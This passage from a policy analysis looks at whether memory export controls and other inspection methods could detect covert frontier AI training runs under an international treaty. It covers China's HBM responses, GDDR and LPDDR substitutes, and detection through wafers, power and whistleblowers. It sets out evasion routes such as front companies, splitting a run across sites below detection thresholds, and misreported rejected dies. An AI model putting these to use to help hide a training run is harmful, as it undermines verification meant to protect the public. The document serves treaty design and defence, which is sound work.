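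The third response was to make HBM in China. AI Frontiers estimates that CXMT and other Chinese makers could produce about 7 million dies in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100. That figure is possible only if "dies" means whole stacks. If it means single layers in eight-layer stacks, the output would be enough for fewer than 80,000 accelerators. CXMT had also stockpiled manufacturing equipment, probably enough to last through 2026 or 2027. The American controls cover some machines for making through-silicon vias, but not those for hybrid bonding.

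It is unclear how many Chinese developers also turned to GDDR or LPDDR for training. Some university groups did, as Puro-2B, MEPipe and RoundPipe show. None of these is a case of a large company moving its frontier training to other memory, but a company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

### Does this preference prove that training needs HBM?

Chinese companies went to great trouble to get HBM when GDDR and LPDDR were freely available. Prices suggest they would have had good reason to do so even if the substitutes worked nearly as well. AI Frontiers values the last 7 million stacks at over $1 billion, or somewhat more than $140 each, so the eight in an Ascend 910C would have cost around $1,150. In the earlier cost estimates, replacing HBM with LPDDR made an H100-class accelerator about 15% less productive in pretraining. On a $31,000 accelerator, that loss is worth about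 $4,600. An Ascend may sell for less, but HBM would still be worth buying at several times the price.

The companies also had little choice in the short term. A processor's memory interfaces are part of its die, so Huawei couldn't attach LPDDR to an Ascend designed for HBM. It would have had to design a new chip, which takes years, and in December 2024 it had only a month to adapt.

Most customers also want accelerators for inference, where bandwidth matters more. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which opposed H20 sales, said the H20 outperformed Huawei's chips, particularly in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it called critical for inference. CSIS warns that without HBM, processors could spend 90% of their time idle. That can happen during decoding with small batches, but it doesn't describe pretraining. We would expect high demand for HBM if companies needed it for inference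 and merely found it useful for pretraining.

The episode also offers some evidence that developers will tolerate very inefficient training hardware. Matching the peak arithmetic of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, compared with 4.7 RTX 5090s. Yet Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes the Institute for Progress as saying that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The institute was arguing for restrictions on the H20 at the time, and the claim doesn't specify how much of the training ran on those chips. H20s are also easier to connect than gaming cards. But if the claim is right, a commercial company facing competition accepted a larger loss of arithmetic per chip than it would have with 5090s.

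A government breaking a treaty would have even less reason to care about efficiency. It wouldn't need to sell its accelerators or run a chatbot at a competitive price, and it might be willing to pay several times as much for a training run that inspectors couldn't detect.

The preference for HBM is still some evidence of its value. China's chip industry has known since at least early 2024 that it might lose its foreign supply of HBM, and it has put great effort into making its own. That effort would make little sense if LPDDR could easily replace HBM in every use. Huawei also has a limited supply of advanced processors, so it needs to get as much work as possible out of each one. A government that relied on the same plants would have the same problem, and might find it harder to obtain the extra processors than to pay for them.

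A better test would come if Chinese companies used up their stocks of HBM before domestic production could replace them. AI Frontiers expects that production to fall far short of demand in 2026, but sales of the H200 could delay the test because each H200 comes with HBM. If Huawei then released a training accelerator with LPDDR and a developer trained a large model on thousands of them, that would be strong evidence that HBM isn't necessary. If Huawei instead left processors unused for lack of HBM, that would be the first good evidence from the controls that the substitutes are worse than the calculations suggest.

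## Could memory controls be extended to GDDR, LPDDR and ordinary DRAM?

A treaty could usefully extend memory controls to GDDR, but not to LPDDR or DDR. Three firms make nearly all GDDR, and most of it goes to a limited number of companies, so inspectors could compare the memory chips sold with the graphics cards and consoles built from them. LPDDR and DDR go into more than a billion phones and computers a year, and a frontier training run would need less than half a percent of one year's LPDDR output. For LPDDR and DDR, a treaty would do better to limit the computing power of finished processors and use memory sales only as supporting evidence.

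### How much of each type does the world make?

World DRAM output in 2026 will be about 40 exabytes (EB), or 40 billion gigabytes, according to a Taiwanese newspaper's projection reported in TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025). Free sources don't break this total down by type of DRAM, so the next table is a rough reconstruction.

| Type | Output per year | Main products | Main makers |
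|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3–4 EB | AI accelerators | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| GDDR | about 1 EB | graphics cards, games consoles | the same three |
| LPDDR | 11 EB or more | phones, laptops, cars, some servers | the same three and CXMT |
| DDR | 24 EB or less | servers, PCs | the same three, CXMT and smaller Taiwanese firms |

The upper HBM figure comes from TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Sees Memory Market to Reach Record US$800B in 2026* (2026), which reports that an executive at the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya expects HBM to account for nearly 10% of DRAM demand in bits. The lower figure is the newspaper's estimate for all high-speed memory in cloud data centres. The LPDDR figure is the number of smartphones made in 2025, 1.25 billion according to I-Connect007's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production*, multiplied by an average of 8.5 GB per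 phone. That average is TrendForce's forecast for 2026, repeated in *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026). The DDR figure is the remainder.

The GDDR figure is the least certain. Makers shipped about 44 million desktop graphics cards in 2025, based on the sum of quarterly figures from I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25*, Jon Peddie Research (2025) and Peddie's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*. If the average card has 10 GB, and laptops, consoles and professional cards together use about as much again, the total is 0.9 EB. The true total could easily be 50% lower or higher.

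CXMT, the main Chinese DRAM producer, matters for LPDDR and DDR but not yet for GDDR. Its share prospectus, *招股说明书* (2025), lists only DDR and LPDDR as main products. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that CXMT makes roughly 9% of the world's DRAM, measured in bits, and expects it to expand from 320,000 wafers a month to 420,000 by 2027. According to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026), CXMT's LPDDR5X runs at 10.7 gigabits per second per wire, matching the speed of phone memory from Korean and American makers.

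### Would a large run show up in the totals?

The next table shows the memory needed for the larger reference run, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes.

| Hardware | Memory needed | Share of one year's output of that type |
|---|---|---|
| 146,000 H100s | 12 PB of HBM | 0.3–0.4% |
| 691,000 RTX 5090s | 22 PB of GDDR | about 2% |
| 287,000 RTX PRO 6000s | 28 PB of GDDR | about 3% |
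| 168,000 LPDDR accelerators | 48 PB of LPDDR | under 0.5% |
| 9,600 Cerebras CS-3s | 0.04 PB of DDR | about 0.0002% |

The Cerebras row counts only the outside memory that holds the training state. The GDDR and LPDDR rows leave out the DDR in the host servers.

None of these amounts would stand out in market statistics. Nanya's executive expects conventional server DRAM to take more than 40% of demand in 2026, while Pant (2026) puts servers at 38% in *Forecast*, a summary from the research firm Gartner. These estimates differ by at least two percentage points, or 0.8 EB, which is about 17 times the 48 PB that the LPDDR accelerators would need. CXMT alone makes that 48 PB in about five days. Phone makers could together free the same amount by cutting 39 MB from every phone.

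A secret HBM run wouldn't show up in the totals either. Inspectors can control HBM only because nearly every lawful buyer makes accelerators. They could extend the control to another type of memory only if it had similarly few buyers.

### Why a control on one type favours another

All these types use the same memory cell, so a manufacturer can move production from one to another when prices or rules change. DRAMeXchange expects suppliers to divide their output between HBM and conventional DRAM based on the outcome of HBM price negotiations. TrendForce reported that the three large makers were moving capacity to GDDR7 in 2025, which contributed to a shortage of the older GDDR6. LPDDR's share of CXMT's product revenue fell from 83% in 2024 to 70% in the first half of 2025. By mid-2026 CXMT was earning more from servers than from phones, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*.

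A limit on HBM would also free a lot of wafer capacity for its substitutes. According to the newspaper estimate in TrendForce, a gigabyte of HBM takes four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and a gigabyte of GDDR7 takes 1.7 times as much. The capacity used for an H100's 80 GB of HBM could therefore produce about 190 GB of GDDR7 or 320 GB of standard DRAM. If LPDDR takes about as much capacity per gigabyte as standard DRAM, that would be more than enough for the 288 GB in the hypothetical LPDDR accelerator.

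Brett Murdock of the chip-design firm Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that this kind of switch is already happening. He said China can hardly get HBM, so its companies use LPDDR5X in their current AI designs and are moving to LPDDR6. He admitted to painting "with a very broad brush", and he didn't say whether any of these designs are for training.

### A performance threshold

The simplest extension would be to lower the American limit on memory bandwidth density, which is now 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A laboratory can test a memory package against such a limit without knowing who will buy it. The limit also covers new products regardless of name, including SPHBM4 and perhaps stacked GDDR. GDDR7 delivers about 0.7 GB/s per square millimetre, so a limit of 0.5 would include it.

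But no limit cleanly separates graphics memory from phone memory. A fast LPDDR5X package of about 170 square millimetres delivers around 0.4 GB/s per square millimetre, and so does a typical GDDR6 chip. LPDDR6 at the speed in Cadence's design would deliver slightly more than 0.5 in the same size package, so new phones could soon exceed the limit. A GDDR7 maker could also get under the limit by putting the same die in a package a third larger. A limit on each package's total bandwidth would prevent that, but buyers could then use more, slower packages.

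The more basic problem is that pretraining needs little memory bandwidth. The LPDDR accelerator reaches 1.4 TB/s by using 18 ordinary memory interfaces at once, so any limit low enough to cover its memory would also cover the memory in new phones.

### Reporting bulk sales

Makers could instead report every buyer who takes more than a set amount of memory in a year. They already record how much each buyer takes, and four companies account for nearly all sales. Suppose the limit were 100 TB, enough for about 12,000 phones. A developer building the LPDDR accelerators for the larger run would need nearly 500 front companies to stay below it. The smaller run, 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, would need only 97 TB of LPDDR or 44 TB of GDDR, so one unreported buyer could supply it.

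Large buyers pose a different problem, because a diversion could go unnoticed among their normal purchases. In July 2026 the Chinese internet company ByteDance signed a five-year agreement with CXMT for server DRAM worth more than $7 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026). The industry sold about $155 billion of DRAM in the second quarter, based on Samsung's revenue and market share in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). With output of about 10 EB a quarter, the average price was around $15 per gigabyte. At that price, ByteDance's agreement covers about 90 PB a year, nearly twice what the LPDDR accelerators would need.

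Reports would have to list each type of memory separately to be useful. ByteDance's server modules wouldn't fit a processor designed for LPDDR, so a cloud company that suddenly bought loose LPDDR packages would look more suspicious than one that bought more DDR.

### End-use declarations

Inspectors would learn more if large buyers also had to declare what the memory was for. A phone maker, for example, could declare how many phones it planned to build, and inspectors could compare that with the number it sold. The United States already sets similar conditions on sales of older HBM to China. According to CSIS, exporters must sell it directly to the end user, not to a distributor, and the buyer can't use it for AI.

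This would be hard to apply to LPDDR and DDR because so much of that memory is sold through intermediaries. CXMT sold 86% of its products by value through distributors in 2024, and 73% in the first half of 2025. A distributor can't declare what its customers will build, so the duty to declare would have to pass to the buyer at each resale. False declarations are also likely. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chip companies had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American equipment exporters. The US agency responsible had only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

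Even honest accounts would have gaps large enough to hide a training run. A company that makes 200 million phones a year, each with 8.5 GB of LPDDR, uses 1.7 EB a year. The 48 PB for the larger run is about 3% of that, and the company could attribute a gap of that size to spare parts, defects and unsold stock.

### Measuring computing power instead

A treaty could also ignore memory and count only the arithmetic speed of the finished processor, since training requires arithmetic whatever kind of memory it uses. Such a rule would treat an H100, an LPDDR accelerator and a Cerebras wafer alike, and it would put no burden on companies that buy memory for phones. Inspectors could apply it at the few plants that make advanced processors.

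However, inspectors couldn't rely on advertised speeds. A state could release a chip for gaming with its arithmetic speed restricted, as Nvidia does with the RTX 5090, and later remove the restriction. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what the die could do with all its circuits enabled and unrestricted.

A limit on each chip would also miss large numbers of weaker ones. The RTX 5060 Ti does about 47 TFLOP/s, so a limit of 100 TFLOP/s would exempt it. Yet about 3 million of them, or 7% of a year's desktop graphics cards, would match the peak arithmetic of the 5090s in the larger run. The MIRI draft deals with this by adding up the chips in a cluster, but inspectors first have to know that the cluster exists, so they would still need reports of bulk sales, of finished cards instead of memory.

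### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already regulates dual-use goods that industry makes in bulk. It sorts chemicals into three schedules and applies lighter rules to those with more peaceful uses.

| Schedule | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sarin, a nerve agent | a country may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and protection |
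| 2 | thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | plants that make, process or consume more than a set amount must declare it, usually one tonne a year |
| 3 | phosgene, used in plastics and once as a weapon | plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspections start at higher quantities than declarations, usually 10 tonnes for Schedule 2 chemicals and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3. The convention also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not a schedule lists it. A memory treaty could copy this structure by requiring declarations from both makers and industrial users of HBM and GDDR, as Schedule 2 does for its chemicals, but only from makers of LPDDR and DDR. A general ban on unauthorised training would apply whatever memory the developer used.

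Memory is easier to regulate than chemicals in one respect, because a handful of companies make nearly all of it, while thousands of chemical plants file declarations. But it is much harder to set a useful declaration limit for memory. Thirty tonnes of phosgene is a militarily significant amount, so a limit at that level is useful. A 10²⁴ FLOP training run needs only as much memory as a small phone maker uses for 12,000 handsets, so a limit low enough to cover the run would also cover small phone makers.

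Inspectors can also test samples from a chemical plant for traces of a banned product. But DRAM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a memory chip holds no usable evidence of how it was used. Industry uses up most chemicals, so the amount available depends largely on current production, whereas a memory chip works for many years and its owner can move it to another machine.

### The burden on consumer markets

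Any control that delayed shipments would be very expensive in 2026. Pant forecast that DRAM supply would fall 6.3% short of demand, that prices would rise by 125%, and that high prices would cut demand for phone and PC memory by 7%. TrendForce expected LPDDR5X contract prices to rise by about 80% in the second quarter alone, according to *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds*. Phone makers were putting less memory in their phones in response, and 8 GB was again becoming the standard for mid-range models. Peddie expected sales of PCs and graphics cards to fall by almost 10% in 2026, partly because of memory prices.

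If phone makers had to wait a month for a licence before each delivery, about 0.9 EB of LPDDR would be held up at any time, more than a third of the year's predicted shortfall of 2.5 EB. Reporting sales afterwards would avoid this delay and would cost large manufacturers little. Console makers could comply most easily, because a few companies buy large, regular quantities for products with a fixed amount of memory. Small PC builders would find it harder, since they buy mixed lots of DDR from distributors and often change their orders.

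Ordinary buyers could stay out of the system. A person who buys a new phone, a laptop and an RTX 5090 has bought less than 100 GB of memory, and the reporting limit is 100 TB. Privacy becomes a problem only if inspectors try to find people who split a large purchase of graphics cards into many small ones. For example, 41 people could each buy an RTX 5090 from a different shop and together exceed the MIRI draft's memory limit for a cluster. Detecting this would require shops to record every customer's identity, which seems excessive for a cluster of that size.

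### Memory already sold

New rules would do nothing about the memory and graphics cards that people already own. Jon Peddie Research forecast in December 2025 that desktop PCs would contain 152 million graphics cards by 2029. Its next quarterly report forecast a total of 172 million. That difference of 20 million is 29 times the number of cards in the larger run, although most of the cards are much weaker than a 5090. A government could collect used cards for years before a treaty took effect, or unsolder their GDDR and put it on new boards.

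TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* describes low inventories of server DRAM in August 2026, so if memory makers began reporting during the shortage, their reports would miss relatively little unsold memory at the plants. Memory held by brokers and device makers would be harder to count, and expecting a treaty would encourage buyers to hoard more.

### What could work for each type

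Bulk reporting combined with end-use declarations looks workable for GDDR. The three makers would report their chip sales, and the companies that mount the chips would declare how many cards and consoles they built. The 5090s in the larger run contain 11 million GDDR7 chips. If the declarations balanced to within 1%, the unexplained remainder would be about 10 PB, less than half the memory in those cards. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing if someone diverted that many chips to an undeclared factory within a year, but they would probably miss the same diversion spread over three years.

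This accounting wouldn't detect a developer who bought finished cards through ordinary channels. To catch those purchases, card makers and distributors would also have to report bulk sales of cards above a certain computing power, including workstation and server models. GDDR is no longer only a gaming product. Naji and Bilbao (2026) point out in *Total Recall*, a report from the investment bank William Blair, that Nvidia designed its Rubin CPX data-centre GPU with GDDR7 instead of HBM.

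The same 1% error in LPDDR would be at least 110 PB, more than twice what the larger run needs, and a Cerebras system's outside memory uses too little DDR to trace. Makers could still report yearly totals and their largest customers by type. Those reports might help if a company that doesn't sell phones or laptops began buying loose LPDDR. But the main control would have to be on the processor. A chip with eighteen LPDDR6 interfaces has 864 data wires, while a phone processor typically has 64, so inspectors could see from its design that it wasn't meant for a phone. Some large desktop processors also use wide LPDDR connections, so inspectors would also need to check the chip's computing power.

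Reporting for either LPDDR or DDR would need China's agreement, because CXMT can supply both. Counterpoint Research expects the company to double its capacity by 2030. Tom's Hardware notes that the spending plans in CXMT's prospectus name no HBM project, although Counterpoint says some of the money will go to HBM3 development. Either way, most of CXMT's growth will probably be in the kinds of memory that would be hardest to control under a treaty.

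## Could inspectors find an HBM-free training cluster by other signs?

Inspectors could probably find an HBM-free cluster large enough for a frontier run but would probably miss one that just reaches the MIRI draft's limit. The larger reference run (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days) takes thousands of logic wafers and more than 200 MW of power, whatever memory the chips use. The smaller run (10²⁴ FLOP) takes at most about 1,400 chips and 1.6 MW, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Gaming cards are hard to track once they leave the factory, but they use so much power that a large cluster is hard to hide. A state's own LPDDR accelerators would use much less power, but the state would have to get the processors from one of a few advanced plants.

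### Logic wafers

TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, and Samsung and Intel make most of the rest. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 plants necessary for making AI chips. An inspectorate could realistically station people at all of them.

Somewhat more plants could make the chips on older processes. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines, so inspectors who tracked only those machines would miss its plants. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 does 312 TFLOP/s, slightly less than a third of an H100's speed. If the LPDDR accelerators for the larger run were that slow, making them would take about 8,500 wafers instead of 2,700, before losses to defects. Together, they would also use nearly twice as much power.

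To check a plant's output, inspectors would compare the wafers it processes with the chips its customers sell. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, and Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggest several of the necessary steps:

1. Inspectors estimate the most wafers the plant could process from its floor area and its number of lithography machines.
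2. They measure how many it actually processes, using instruments on the machines and records of the materials the plant buys.
3. They list the designs in production. Each design needs its own masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print a circuit, so an inventory of masks is also an inventory of designs.
4. For each design, they multiply wafers by dies per wafer, subtract the rejects and compare the result with the number of chips packaged and sold.
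5. They watch the exits for shipments that the plant hasn't declared.

Rejected dies are the weakest part of this accounting, because the plant decides which dies have failed. If it wrongly counted 5% of dies as rejects, or about three per wafer of H100-sized processors, the error over 53,000 wafers would cover all 168,000 LPDDR accelerators in the larger run. Inspectors would have to test rejects themselves or watch the plant destroy them, as Baker suggests for retired chips.

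Comparing total wafer numbers would not be enough to find a cluster. At a plant that processes a million wafers a year, the 5090s for the larger run would account for 1% of output and the LPDDR accelerators for 0.3%. By comparison, the 1.25 billion phones made in 2025 took roughly two million wafers, assuming one processor of about 100 mm² per phone, though some of those wafers came from older processes. The smaller run takes only 5 to 20 wafers. Plants move wafers in sealed carriers that hold 25, so one carrier could supply the whole run.

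Inspectors would therefore have to judge each design. Phone processors are easier to judge because they are small and have few memory wires. Car chips are harder. Tesla, for example, might also use its AI5 for training, so inspectors would have to check how many of the chips went into cars. Counting wafers would not help with gaming chips, because making and selling them is legal and the violation begins only when someone collects enough cards in one place.

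### Switches, optical modules and network cards

Each server in a large cluster has one or more network cards, which connect to a first layer of "leaf" switches. A second layer of "spine" switches connects the leaf switches to each other. Copper cables work only up to about 3 metres, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Longer connections need optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. The paper cites a design for 8,192 GPUs with 256 leaf switches and 36 spine switches, or one leaf switch for every 32 GPUs.

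The next table applies that ratio to both reference runs, assuming one connection per H100 or LPDDR accelerator and one per server of eight 5090s, as in the Puro-2B cluster.

| | Connections, smaller run | Leaf switches, smaller run | Connections, larger run | Leaf switches, larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 292 | 10 | 146,000 | 4,600 |
| LPDDR accelerator | 337 | 11 | 168,000 | 5,300 |
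| RTX 5090 | 173 | 6 | 86,000 | 2,700 |

The gaming cluster has nearly five times as many processors as the H100 cluster but could need fewer network parts. More parts would make it run better, but a government that wanted to avoid attention could accept the slower network. H100s and similar accelerators also use special switches to exchange data within a server or rack. These switches are a better sign of AI training than ordinary network switches, but gaming cards don't use them.

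Fairly few companies make the main networking parts. *FinanceHarness* (2026), which describes an automated system for financial research, includes a sample report that lists Arista, Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco for switching and Coherent and Lumentum for optics. Arista's newest switches use Broadcom's chips, so inspectors could cover several brands by monitoring one chip supplier. But the list only names companies for investors to consider, without their market shares, and it leaves out Chinese firms such as Innolight, one of the largest makers of optical modules.

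The bigger problem is that ordinary data centres buy the same parts. Nvidia's networking revenue was $14.8 billion in one quarter, according to the same sample report. The network for the larger run on 5090s, estimated earlier at $0.26 billion, would be less than 2% of that.

Low-communication training makes these purchases even less distinctive, because only chips at the same site need a fast network. If a government divided the larger run's 5090s among 80 sites, each site would need about 34 leaf switches, an unremarkable order for a company data centre. Monitoring outside traffic wouldn't help inspectors much either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the distinctive traffic of training stays on a cluster's internal network. Dividing a run among sites would put some of that traffic on outside lines, in regular bursts, but a state could send it over lines that it controls.

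*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests limiting interconnect to prevent training, rather than using it to detect training. It describes high-bandwidth interconnection as essential for frontier training with current methods, and suggests building chips that communicate quickly only within a fixed group or that limit how many other chips they can connect to. This could work for new accelerators from cooperating companies, but it wouldn't affect gaming cards that people already own, and a state designing its own chips could leave the limit out.

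### Power and heat

Almost all the electricity a cluster uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as three features that distinguish AI data centres in satellite images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI also uses land-use maps and permits for gas turbines.

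Koopmanschap and Barten analyse how detection changes with the size of a site, measured in H100-equivalents of about 1 kilowatt each. RTX 5090s use 3.9 times as much power for the same arithmetic, so the last column divides each size by 3.9.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? | Same power with RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | yes, if nobody hides it | 2,600 H100-equivalents |
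| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | with difficulty | 260 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | no | 26 |

A site that draws 10 MW is conspicuous because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. Ten thousand H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

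The 10 MW threshold comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but warn that the threshold applies only if nobody is hiding the site. They conclude that if a government hides its clusters, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

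The 10 MW threshold might correspond to even less computing power than the table suggests. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW including servers and network, or 1.5 kW each. At that rate, 10 MW would supply about 6,700 H100s, or enough 5090s to match the computing power of 1,700 H100s.

The power that gaming cards need therefore helps inspectors considerably, but not enough to enforce the MIRI draft. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, a 10 MW site could do about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 5090s, which is nine times the draft's limit, or 34 times the limit with H100s. Scher and Thiergart also cite an improvement in chips' performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site built two years from now could do about two and a half times as much.

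Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use large amounts of power day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Inspectors also need the electricity company's cooperation, and the company's records may not include a site that generates its own power.

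Teague and colleagues found that power and cooling were manageable for underwater data centres, but maintenance was a severe obstacle. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely than underwater ones.

### Should inspectors track chips or look for data centres?

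Scher and Thiergart would do both but rely more on tracking chips, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They expect that a government with enough chips could hide them in many clusters of about 5,000. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW if it used H100s, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a government would accept the cost even if dividing a run among 20 sites made it 30% more expensive. They also note that most data centres have nothing to do with AI (over 80% of the industry's power went to other work in 2024) and that governments would resist inspections of sensitive ones.

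Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch AI's public research supports this. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

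These figures are for AI accelerators, and gaming cards weaken the argument in two ways. First, they are much harder to track. Makers ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year to shops and computer builders, so inspectors couldn't work out a similar upper limit on how many a government might have collected. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement began. But new gaming cards would keep reaching the public, so inspectors would have to keep searching.

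Second, clusters of gaming cards are easier to see. Matching 5,000 H100s would take about 23,600 RTX 5090s and 23 MW of power, well above the satellite threshold. Looking for sites is therefore more useful for gaming cards, relative to tracking chips, than Scher and Thiergart's argument implies. Their argument still holds for a state's own LPDDR accelerators, which use only slightly more power than H100s.

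### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice an attempt to pool large numbers of consumer graphics cards. They give no detailed argument for this, but nuclear history offers some support. Baker looked at the four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites. The investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War. The sample is small and can't include programmes that nobody discovered.

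Intelligence can also be slow. Baker notes that the United States publicly accused Russia of developing a banned missile about five years after the development began. A frontier cluster would take years to build, which gives agencies time to notice, but a government that already had 1,400 graphics cards could finish the smaller run in 100 days.

A larger project also has more people who might report it. If the larger run used 80 sites with 20 staff each, and each person independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of the 1,600 would do so is about 80%. With a team of 50, which would be plenty for the smaller run, the chance is about 5%. The real odds are unknown and would depend on how dangerous it was to speak out.

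Governments can improve these odds by offering secure reporting channels, legal protection and rewards, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people whose reports of misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch led to a $415 million settlement in 2016 later received $83 million in total. Because a government could stop its employees from contacting anyone abroad, Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. Interviews work only for people inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* treats whistleblower programmes as a complete layer of verification because an informant could reveal almost any kind of violation.

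### How three kinds of cheating would look

**A state that buys gaming cards** for the larger run would need 691,000 of them, for about $4.6 billion at November 2026 prices. That is only 1.6% of a year's desktop graphics cards, but a much larger share of the most powerful ones. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching for sudden surges in imports and asking banks to flag large hardware purchases. Shell companies could hide some of this, but suppliers, shippers and the people assembling 86,000 servers would all see part of the operation, so Scher and Thiergart's expectation is plausible at this scale. The smaller run would need 1,381 cards, for about $9 million. A large computer shop could order that many without attracting attention, so their expectation has little support at that scale.

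A state with its own chip plant wouldn't need to buy accelerators, so inspectors would learn little from customs and bank records. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a plant for frontier AI chips in secret, because it would be too large and complex. The greater risk is a known plant that inspectors can't enter or whose chip designs they can't examine. With full access, they should easily notice 2,700 wafers of an unexplained processor with hundreds of memory wires. Otherwise, they would have to rely on detecting power use and the many engineers needed to design the chip and write its software.

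A state could use many sites and keep each one just below 10 MW. The next table shows how many sites the larger run would need. The third column assumes that fast private lines let all the sites work together without loss. The last column assumes that the sites communicate rarely and therefore need extra computing power. The estimate of that extra power uses Epoch AI's rough extrapolation from eight groups of chips.

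| Hardware | Total power | Sites, fast lines | Sites, little communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, for comparison | 204 MW | 21 | about 40 |
| LPDDR accelerator | 235 MW | 24 | about 50 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 295 MW | 30 | about 70 |
| RTX 5090 | 795 MW | 80 | about 230 |

Hiding 24 sites of LPDDR accelerators seems feasible for a large country, but hiding 80 to 230 sites of gaming cards would be much harder, since the world may have fewer than 1,400 data centres above 10 MW. Each 1 MW site would be harder to spot, but the state would need ten times as many sites, even with fast lines between them, and far more people would know about them.

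### Which signs are most reliable?

This ranking assumes that inspectors can enter the main logic plants and that the state makes some effort to hide its cluster. It is a judgement based on the estimates above, because nobody has tested these methods against a hidden AI cluster.

| Sign | Larger run, gaming cards | Larger run, own LPDDR chips | Smaller run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | 1st: good | 2nd: fair | 3rd: very poor |
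| Human sources | 2nd: fair to good | 3rd: fair | 1st: poor |
| Interconnect | 3rd: poor | 4th: poor | 4th: almost none |
| Logic wafers | 4th: none | 1st: good | 2nd: poor for own chips, none for gaming cards |

Wafer monitoring and power detection complement each other best. A government that avoids the monitored plants by buying gaming cards needs about four times as much power as it would with H100s, and one that uses an older plant also needs more power than it would with current chips. To use less power, a government must get its processors from the most advanced plants, where inspectors are most likely to be watching. Inspectors could also use reports of bulk card sales to decide which regions to search for sites.

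Human sources can reveal a site that satellites miss, but a tip is useful only if inspectors can act on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that they first ask for an explanation, then carry out a focused investigation, and demand a temporary pause if doubts remain. The IAEA gained broader rights to visit undeclared sites through agreements called Additional Protocols, which it introduced after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme. Seismic and acoustic sensors could help inspectors confirm a suspected site, even one underground. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as tools for checking a site rather than finding one, because someone has to place them nearby.

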